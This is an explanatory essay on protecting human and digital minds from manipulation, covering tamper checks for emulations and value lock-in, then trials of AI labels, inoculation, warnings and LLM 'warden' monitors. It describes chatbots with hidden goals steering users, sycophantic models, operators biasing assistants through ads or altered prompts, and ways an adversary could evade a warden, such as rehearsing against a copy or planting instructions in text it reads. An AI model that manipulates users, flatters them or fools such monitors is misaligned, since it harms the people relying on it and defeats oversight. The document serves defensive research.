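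Copies of a mind that receive the same inputs in the same order stay identical, so computers can detect tampering by comparing them digit by digit, but an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. Copies that live separate lives would react differently, but they would no longer match even if nobody had interfered. They could still vote on decisions, such as whether to sign the mill's contract, though a disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean that someone had interfered with one of them.

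A trusted fingerprint protects the baker better than a vote does, because one intact copy is then enough to restore her. With three copies, the attacker has to alter all of them. If the risks to the copies are independent, his chance of success is one in a million, compared with about one in 3,400 under a vote.

But a thief needs to steal only one copy of the baker to rehearse attacks on her. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 4.9% with five copies and 10.5% with eleven. Encrypting the backups reduces this risk, and the baker can split the key among five friends so that any three can rebuild it but no two can.

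### How long values could last

Voting works far better when the copies repair themselves after every period. If the risks were independent, a group of three copies would still have about a 26% chance of failing at some point in 1,000 periods, while a group of eleven would have about a 0.04% chance in a million periods.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) build on this reliability in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, would make it possible to store complex values digitally, in far more detail than a written constitution. Digital error correction could keep the stored values exact, and keeping copies in many places would let the values survive a disaster that destroyed some of the copies. They conclude that institutions could easily become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent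 action would interrupt them. They think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's powers set it up and let it defend itself.

The error correction step is the best supported, since engineers already correct errors on a small scale. The storage material doesn't have to last. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013) describes an attempt to make a data carrier that survives for over a million years, because magnetic storage can't, but an institution with working computers could copy its data onto new disks every few years.

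Keeping stored data unchanged is easier than preserving values in practice, because someone has to apply the old values to situations their authors never imagined. A stored mind could do this better than a document, but it would need to learn about the new world, and learning might change it. The institution could restart the mind from its saved state for every question, as Shulman proposed for emulated workers, but the mind would then have to learn about the world again each time.

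The exception for intelligent action matters more here, because any deliberate attack on a mind falls under it. Error correction deals with accidents, so against an adversary the argument depends on the institution having no serious rival and no flaw shared by every copy. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a shared flaw in each period, the chance of failure within 1,000 periods is 63%, however many copies there are.

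### Preserving the wrong values

If someone implanted the baker's trust in the mill before she took her first fingerprint, every later check would pass, and restoring a backup would restore the trust. If she ran five copies and one worked out that the mill was cheating her, the other four would outvote it and overwrite it as damaged. The tools preserve whatever values a mind has when it starts using them, including mistakes it would eventually have corrected.

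Formation Research, a group that studies how bad situations could become permanent, accepts that a digital mind could stay stable and worries that a digital ruler could therefore rule indefinitely without changing. It notes that each new leader of North Korea brought some change despite efforts to keep the regime as it was, whereas a digital ruler would have no successors. The group suggests adding random noise to such a system's weights, restarting it regularly, or designing it to stop working after a time.

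The group concedes that noise would probably make the system worse at most things, and that regular restarts fail if the system can redesign itself. A ruler that wanted to last could also undo the noise with backups and voting among copies. The noise and restarts would therefore have to be in place before the system gained power, and its makers would have to want them. An attacker could use the same methods to wreck a mind with good values.

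### Deciding which version is authentic

A living mind's fingerprint changes every day, so a mismatch doesn't show whether growth or tampering caused it. A stricter check may be possible if the baker's program always gives the same result from the same starting point and inputs. A friend could run yesterday's copy through a recording of everything she saw and heard since, then compare the fingerprints. A mismatch would mean that something other than her experiences had changed her. But the friend would need as much computing as the day itself took, and would learn everything about her day. The check would also miss an attacker who had staged some of the experiences, for example by faking a call from her sister.

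Somebody still has to decide what the correct version is. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a guide from an internet standards body, treats trust as a choice and divides this job among several parties. One supplies the reference values that describe a good state, another sets the policy for judging the evidence, and whoever relies on the result decides what to do about it. A company can easily make these decisions for its laptops, but whoever made them for a digital mind would have great power over it.

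Suppose the baker decides on Friday to sell the bakery, and a trustee who suspects an intruder restores Monday's copy of her. This rescues her if there was an intruder, but if she had thought about the sale all week, it erases both the week and her decision. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer that restarts a machine in a known good state if reports that the machine is healthy stop arriving. For a mind, it would be safer to pause it, keep both versions and investigate.

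Over long periods, these decisions depend more on institutions than on mathematics. *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects* proposes basing the authenticity of preserved documents on keys that trustworthy institutions publish and often change. A mind that outlived those institutions would need new ones to vouch for its authenticity.

### Whoever runs the hardware

Even perfect protection of the baker's file would not protect her from the person who owns the computer. He could show her a false world without changing a digit of her file. If her sister signed the messages she sent, he couldn't forge one, but he could still delay them or throw them away. He could also run the baker slowly, switch her off, or restart her from an old copy with a valid signature. She might have no way to find out from inside the machine.

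A digital mind's best protection is outside the computer it runs on. A friend could send it a new random number every hour and expect a signed reply containing that number, so that the computer's owner couldn't reuse an old reply. If the replies stopped, the friend would know something was wrong, but would need a court, or a clean copy of the mind on someone else's computer, to do anything about it.

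### Compared with a brain

A biological brain has none of these protections. Nobody can take its fingerprint, because it changes constantly and no scanner can read it in enough detail. But an attacker can't easily edit it, steal a copy of it or restart it from last week, and would have to confine a person to control everything they see.

Emulations differ most from biological people in how they can recover. A woman whose beliefs a cult has changed may get over it with time and help, but nobody can give her back the mind she had before. An emulation's friends could restore an earlier version of it in minutes if they had a clean copy and a computer the cult didn't control.

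## Warnings, training and AI systems that watch for manipulation

A biological mind can't be restored from a backup, so it needs protection before or during the conversation that would change it. Researchers have tested several protections, from a label identifying a chatbot as AI to a second AI model that reads the conversation and advises the user. Labels have almost no effect, training in advance helps a little, and warnings about a chatbot's purpose can halve its influence. Software that comments on a conversation as it happens has produced some of the largest reductions in influence. The trials used different tasks and measures, so this ranking is only approximate.

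### Labels that identify AI

Lawmakers who require AI labels often hope people will read a message more critically if they know a machine wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

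In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labeling a message as AI-written made it less persuasive. They chose policies on which few people held firm views, which gave the label a good chance to matter. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet the messages moved them about as much as they moved people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Only older people reacted differently, moving about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

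Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. The week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested such a label in live chats with 1,500 UK adults. The chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout. The data rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

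In the live chats, 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Prior knowledge can't explain the earlier result, because only 31% of people who read an unlabelled message guessed that an AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that an argument built on evidence seems credible whoever wrote it. If so, labels may matter more for messages that depend on the speaker's experience or feelings, such as a fake personal story.

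### Training people in advance

The best-known form of training is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People first meet a weakened version of a misleading argument, usually with an explanation of what is wrong with it, so that they can resist the full-strength version later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, in the ad slot before a video.

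*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of false information by 0.36 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average inoculated person would find false information less credible than about 64% of untrained people do. Inoculation also raised the credibility of true information by 0.20 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on whether people intended to share false information.

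A trained person might believe fewer false claims because she has become better at spotting them, or because she has become more doubtful of all claims. Suppose she accepted 70 of 100 true claims and 40 of 100 false ones before training, and accepts 54 true ones and 25 false ones after it. She believes 15 fewer falsehoods, but by the standard measure she is no better at telling true from false, only harder to convince.

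*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* examined an online game in which players learn the techniques of disinformation by using them. Players became more inclined to judge any tweet false, with little if any improvement in telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found the same pattern when they reanalysed five earlier experiments. The original report on one of those experiments had left out people's ratings of three true tweets, and without such ratings general suspicion looks like better judgement.

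Other evidence suggests that people don't become suspicious of everything. The meta-analysis found that people believed true information more, which would not happen if they doubted everything. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that training people to think about accuracy helped them slightly in judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, with an effect of 0.11. The training made no meaningful difference to their judgement of true statements or of false ones in favour of action, so it didn't make them cynical.

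The protection also fades. In 2025, Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, but the effect of games seemed to wear off faster. Reminders strengthened the protection when it was fading.

Most of this research concerns misleading posts, but a chatbot can change its argument when the first one fails. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore taught people about the chatbot itself. People in the tutorial acted as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and picking the replies that earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Then 274 people talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no reason, or recommended a hotel.

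The tutorial lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42% (p = 0.045). A chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people would now persuade about 37%. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the swindler, which Fan and colleagues read as a sign of discernment. But fewer people who had taken the tutorial donated to the charity at all, and fewer chose the recommended hotel, so the tutorial seems to have reduced harmless persuasion too. Fan and colleagues measured the effect only once, in the same session as the training.

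### Warnings about what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They reported arguing back more and thought worse of the campaign, but they were not noticeably angrier. A campaign could lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

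A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning that language models make mistakes, can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced how far chatbots shifted political views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). That was only about 2 points on the 100-point scale, because these chatbots moved people less than those in some other trials. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

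Warnings did much less in two settings where the chatbot offered people something they wanted. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the researchers told chatbot users about the promotion beforehand and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

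Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. People who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they had been right and about as unwilling to make amends. The results do not rule out a small effect.

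One possible explanation is that the political chatbots usually argued against people's existing views, so a warning gave people a reason to defend a position they already held. A shopper with no favourite has little reason to resist the promoted book, and someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may be glad to hear that she was right. If so, warnings would probably help less against chatbot companions, since flattery seems to be a large part of how those go wrong.

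*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings given while a chatbot was manipulating people. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could open it to read an explanation. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people without the tags, a reduction of 78%.

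The tags were accurate because the chatbot had to record its tactic before writing each reply, and no real manipulator would provide such a record. When Smith and colleagues had a separate model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more than chance. The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore best read as what a nearly perfect detector might achieve.

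In all these warning trials, the chatbot was steering people, so every warning was correct, and a user who disbelieved everything the chatbot said would have looked perfectly protected. Orchinik and Rand found no clear fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether people who had read the warning would still take good advice.

### The warden trial

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a warden in a study of 120 people, half of whom had one. Each person made four decisions with an AI assistant's help. The assistant was honest in two of them, chosen at random, and was an adversary with a hidden goal in the other two.

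The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary commercial model weaker than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash. It had access to the conversation but not to the adversary's private reasoning. After each of the assistant's messages, it either did nothing or sent the user a two- or three-sentence note with one concrete suggestion. It could not change or block anything.

Without a warden, the adversary got the decision it wanted in 65.4% of conversations. With one, it succeeded in 30.4%. The effect varied between decisions:

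| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success | What the warden did to honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | The fund with a high fee for the broker | 45 pp | Made some people too worried about the worst case |
| What files a coding assistant may open | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 pp | Led people to share single files instead of a folder |
| Which strategy to pitch to a board | The bold one, which would probably pay less | 38 pp | Led more people to the better choice |
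| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 pp (could be chance) | Mistook ordinary discussion of trade-offs for steering |

In conversations with honest assistants, the warden cut the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points on average. Its false alarms show how this happened. When an honest assistant raised doubts about a candidate the user preferred, the warden described this as an attempt to overturn her decision. Good advisers also raise such doubts, and a model that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell them from manipulators.

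A warden can be useful without naming the manipulation tactic correctly, which may explain why it succeeded even though Smith and colleagues failed to detect tactics from text. Some of its notes addressed the decision itself. For example, it advised an investor to stick to her own calculation of expected returns. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a second adviser, and the trial can't separate this from the benefit of spotting manipulation. The warden might help less with questions of politics or values, where there is no calculation to go back to.

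The trial also tested personalisation. In one of each person's two adversarial conversations, the adversary received that person's Big Five scores and answers to questions about programming, investing and chatbots. With this information, its success rate changed by −0.2 points in the file decision, +3.7 in the investment, −18.8 in hiring and +20.1 in the board pitch. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each comes from comparing two groups of about 30 conversations, so chance can easily produce swings of 20 points. The results are consistent with the small gains from tailoring in larger trials, but this trial was too small to detect anything short of a very large effect.

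### Weak wardens against strong adversaries

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. These covered 14 decisions, some with much higher stakes, such as whether to give an AI system in a sealed test environment access to the internet. In most conversations, the strongest model they tested from a developer played the adversary and the weakest from the same developer played the user.

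| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the adversary | 10.8% |

A weak warden thus gave most of the protection of a strong one. A small model would cost less and could run on the user's own phone, so nobody else would have to read her conversations. A weak warden may work because noticing pressure is easier than applying it well. But the gap between the models was modest, and the result doesn't show that a weak warden could follow an adversary whose methods it had no concept of.

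The adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed alert. Telling the simulated user to be on guard against manipulation, without any warden, worked nearly as well as some wardens but worse than the best ones.

The simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so the size of these effects may not carry over to people. The wardens also interfered more with honest assistants, reducing their success by 14.8 points across all 14 decisions.

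### When a warden does more good than harm

Whether a warden helps overall depends on how many conversations are adversarial. Call that share p. In the trial with people, the warden prevented 35.0 successful manipulations per 100 adversarial conversations, and lost 8.6 good decisions per 100 honest ones. If a lost good decision is as bad as a successful manipulation, the warden does more good than harm when

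35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 8.6/(35.0 + 8.6) = 8.6/43.6, or about 20%.

Few people face an adversary in one conversation out of five. Suppose that 1% of a person's 1,000 conversations with chatbots are adversarial. The warden would prevent between three and four manipulations and spoil about 85 good decisions. It would be worth having only if each manipulation did at least 24 times as much damage as a spoiled decision.

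Manipulation is sometimes that much worse than a lost good decision. Someone who turns down a good fund can usually buy it next week, but the Arup employee couldn't get the money back. If a manipulation is k times as bad as a lost good decision, the threshold becomes 8.6/(8.6 + 35.0k). The simulations give higher thresholds because the simulated wardens prevented less manipulation and caused more good decisions to be lost.

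| How much worse a manipulation is | Adversarial share needed, trial with people | Adversarial share needed, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times worse | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times worse | 0.25% | 0.66% |

The 20% threshold is rough because the 8.6-point loss behind it comes from only about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without, which leaves a margin of around 10 points either way. The true threshold could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The 8.6 points also include some harmless caution, such as when a person pastes in the text of one file instead of opening a folder and still gets her website.

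Given this calculation, it makes more sense to switch a warden on when the stakes are high or the other party is a stranger than to have it comment on everything. The baker could use it when a mill's chatbot offers her a five-year contract, and leave it off when she asks for help with a spreadsheet. A patient manipulator could get around this by first winning her trust in ordinary conversations, so the warden might need to read those too and stay silent until a large decision comes up.

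Another way to reduce the drawbacks of warnings is to send fewer of them. In the simulations, the warden graded each alert as medium or high risk. It sent more than twice as many high-risk alerts in adversarial conversations as in honest ones, but fewer medium-risk alerts. A medium-risk alert was therefore, if anything, a sign that the assistant was honest. Dropping the medium-risk alerts might sacrifice little protection, though nobody has tested this.

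Even a high-risk alert means little when adversaries are rare. If such an alert is twice as likely in an adversarial conversation as in an ordinary one, and 1% of conversations are adversarial, an alert raises the chance that the conversation is adversarial from 1% to about 2%. A user who gets many false alarms will probably learn to ignore alerts. Smith and colleagues name this habituation as a risk for their tags, and the warden trial, with four conversations per person, was too short to detect it.

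### Warning, rewriting and blocking

A warden is the mildest kind of cognitive firewall, which is a system that sits between a mind and its sources of information and blocks, rewrites or flags attempts at manipulation. These three actions differ in how much they leave the user to decide.

| Action | What the user sees | What the system decides for her | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The original message and a note | Nothing | She can ignore the note |
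| Rewriting | A changed message | Which parts carry information and which only apply pressure | She may lose a fact without knowing it |
| Blocking | Nothing, or a notice | Whether the message deserves her attention | She loses the whole message |

Suppose the mill's agent tells the baker that his offer ends at midnight. A warden could suggest that she ask for the deadline in writing. A filter that rewrites messages would delete the deadline and leave the price. That would protect her if the deadline is false, but she could lose the contract if it is real. A filter that blocked the agent would also keep her from learning about the low price.

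Warnings respect a person's judgement most but protect her least. The adversary still succeeded in 30.4% of conversations in which a warden was free to object. Blocking could in principle stop nearly every attack that the filter recognised, but each false alarm would also block honest advice, and she could not overrule it. The warden's false alarms were common enough to make this a serious drawback. None of these trials compared the three actions on people.

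Blocking is easier to justify when a message gives no reasons, as with the flashing patterns that broadcasters already screen out. Limiting a chatbot's speed and message length leaves the content of its argument alone. Blocking arguments and offers is harder to justify, because even a manipulative message may contain something the user would want to know.

Smith and colleagues raise a different worry, that flagging each trick may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking when they would do better to leave. In their study, 40.5% of people's messages contained no pushback despite the warnings, and people who pushed back less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal. People also disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. A firewall could offer to end the conversation or pass it to another assistant, leaving the decision to the user.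 The study required people to send at least seven messages, so it couldn't show how many would have left.

### Adversaries that know about the warden

All of these results come from adversaries that were not trying to beat the defence. The general instructions that Wachowiak and colleagues published for their adversary don't mention a warden. A real attacker would soon learn that many targets had one and could respond in several ways.

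A persuader could avoid the tactics that trigger the warden. In the trial, the warden had instructions to look for false urgency, borrowed authority, guilt and growing pressure. Arguing with facts and evidence, which worked best in the large political trials, would show none of those signs.

An attacker could also practise against the warden, because it ran on a model that anyone can use. He could set up his own copy, try thousands of messages on it and send only those that triggered no alert. This is like rehearsing on a stolen copy of a digital mind, except that the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Keeping the warden's instructions secret would make his copy less accurate, and using several wardens built on different models would make it harder to find one message that got past them all.

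An attacker can also target the warden, because it has to read what the attacker writes. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they process, so a message could contain a passage meant to convince the warden that the conversation is a harmless test. The attacker could instead provoke constant alarms until the user turned the warden off, or tell her that the alerts come from a faulty program. A weak warden may be much easier to fool than a strong one, but the simulations can't show how much easier because nobody attacked the warden in them.

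A harder test would train the adversary against the warden before exposing people to it. It would also need honest assistants, since a warden tuned to catch subtler attacks would probably raise more false alarms. The test's designers would have to decide who tunes the warden and on whose behalf, because a system that flags advice as suspicious can itself steer people.

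## Who controls the filter

A warden or a cognitive firewall protects its user only while it serves her interests. Suppose the baker asks her assistant to find flour suppliers, and it reads five mills' websites and shows her three. If the mill's agent can make the assistant drop the two cheapest, he doesn't have to argue with her. She will compare three honest offers, reason well and still sign a worse contract than she could have had.

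An adversary would therefore rather control the assistant than argue against it. The assistant already has data on her finances and habits, so he doesn't need to buy it. She uses the assistant for every decision, so it can influence her slightly many times instead of strongly once. It can also influence her by leaving things out. She can check a false claim she has seen, but she won't know to check for an offer she never saw. Even learning that two mills were missing would prove little, because a filter that nobody has tampered with also leaves out most of what it receives.

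### How far trusted assistants shift opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

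The assistants also changed people's answers to a survey after the task. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts, since people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's view. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

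Jakesch and colleagues used strong instructions and measured opinions only once, in the same session. A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and a shift even among people who accepted no suggestions. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

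Fisher, Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in conversation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then discuss their budgets with a version of GPT-3.5 that had been told to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

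Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions used, so software that looks for manipulative tactics would probably not have told them apart. The conservative version emphasised safe citizens and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and vulnerable residents. About 54% of the people who talked with a biased version recognised the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection.

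A short AI summary can shift opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. People who saw an AI summary moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its position, compared with those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do.

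All these effects are modest, and the researchers measured them within minutes. Most of the change in the long persuasion trials had faded after ten months. But a filter that someone uses every day could renew its influence before it fades. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

### Commercial interest

A filter is captured when it comes to serve some end other than its user's own judgement. Its owner can capture it most easily, and advertising gives the owner a reason to. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, to adults on its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October the advertisements had reached 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ChatGPT had an audience of 1.2 billion people a week.

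OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence answers. The company labels ads, keeps them away from health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model works out, over several turns, what the user wants. So the system that picks the ads has much of the information a manipulator would want, and only company policy separates it from the system that writes the answers.

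None of these sources describes an ad changing an answer, but there are signs of commercial pressure on the boundary between the two. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that an ad with no box and a label off to one side replaced a shaded box with an unmissable "sponsored" label. OpenAI replies that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. In September it also began testing business-sponsored agents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

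An operator who wanted to influence the answers could do so easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, after only a mild instruction to favour it. Its own experiments on twelve models suggest that a user can avoid this influence by asking for a comparison table, in a request of about twenty words. But the user first has to suspect that the answers are biased, and an operator who knew about this defence could instruct the model to resist it.

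Engineers are already working on ways to place ads inside the answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes one method and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that an ad is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. A secret commission for recommending the mill would probably break that rule, but the rule could be enforced only if someone discovered the commission.

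### Changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, shows how quickly someone can change what a filter tells millions of people. On 14 May 2025, it began replying to unrelated questions on X, including one about a picture of a dog, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

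Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had given a similar explanation in February, when altered instructions kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation, and had blamed a former OpenAI employee.

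Outsiders cannot tell whether a rogue employee, an intruder or the owner made such a change. People noticed this one because it was clumsy. A version that mentioned South Africa only when someone asked about the country might have lasted for months.

Publishing prompts helps less than it seems to. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. In July, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that text xAI blamed for a series of antisemitic replies did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

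### Governments, intruders, training and flattery

A government can take control of a filter by giving its owner an order. China's 2023 rules on generative AI openly require services to uphold "core socialist values". Other orders are secret. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from new British users. The government had reportedly ordered it to provide access, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. That dispute was about access to data, but a government could use a similar power to control what an assistant leaves out, and its users would not be told.

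An attacker needs only one weak point, such as an employee's password or the system that delivers updates. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, and nearly 18,000 customers installed it. An attacker can also plant instructions in web pages that the assistant reads, without breaking into the company's systems.

Training can bias a filter without anyone intending it. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on two little-known topics. That shift might reflect a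 bias from training, or people might have learned facts that favoured the liberal side.

The user can also capture her own filter by rewarding it for flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable, and said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. In the newspaper *De Standaard*, Ginis and Klein call such a system an unconscious attacker, since it tells people what they want to hear without aiming to manipulate them. They add that people whose thinking has been exploited are often the last to realise it. High ratings then make the problem look like success. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning label doesn't reliably help.

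### One filter or ten

Suppose that everyone uses the same filter, and that it has a 5% chance of capture over some period. There is then a 5% chance that everyone is under the influence of whoever captured it. Now suppose that ten filters each serve a tenth of the population, and that each has an independent 5% chance of capture. The chance that five or more fall is

sum over k from 5 to 10 of C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k) ≈ 0.00006,

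or about 0.006%, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k filters out of ten.

On average, 5% of the population is affected whether there is one filter or ten. Having ten raises the chance that at least one is captured to 40%, but most people would nearly always still have an uncompromised filter, so they could notice that the others were seeing something different. With a single filter, nobody has anything to compare it with.

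This advantage disappears if all ten filters run on the same underlying model, whoever owns them. Voting among copies of a digital mind fails for the same reason when all the copies share a flaw. In the table, each filter's total chance of capture is still 5%.

| Arrangement | At least one filter captured | At least half of people affected |
|---|---|---|
| One filter for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent filters | 40% | 0.006% |
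| Ten filters, half of each one's risk from a shared model | 25% | 2.5% |
| Ten filters, all of the risk from a shared model | 5% | 5% |

If the filters share half of their risk, the chance that at least half of the population is affected is about 400 times as high as with independent filters. The ten filters also need to serve similar numbers of people. If one served 60%, that chance would be back to 5%, even with no shared risk.

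Using different models wouldn't make the filters fully independent. A government can give the same order to every company in its territory, one large advertiser can pay them all, and models trained on similar text may share its biases. The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows how often capture happens, partly because successful cases are the least likely to be discovered.

### Remedies and the objections to them

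Middleware is software from an independent company that ranks or removes what a platform sends its user, who can switch to another supplier if she is dissatisfied. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2020 to reduce the power of large platforms over public debate. The social network Bluesky already lets people choose feeds and labelling services made by others. But to choose well, a user must know which filters are honest, and the experiments on writing assistants suggest that she often can't tell. Most people would probably keep the default anyway. The middleware company would also need to see her messages, so one more business could misuse them.

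Running the model on her own device would keep her data private and stop the company from changing the model unnoticed. This fits what *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) calls "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away freedom. But someone else trained the model, and it would still have its biases. She also needs updates, and whoever supplies them can change the model. If she refuses them, known flaws stay unfixed.

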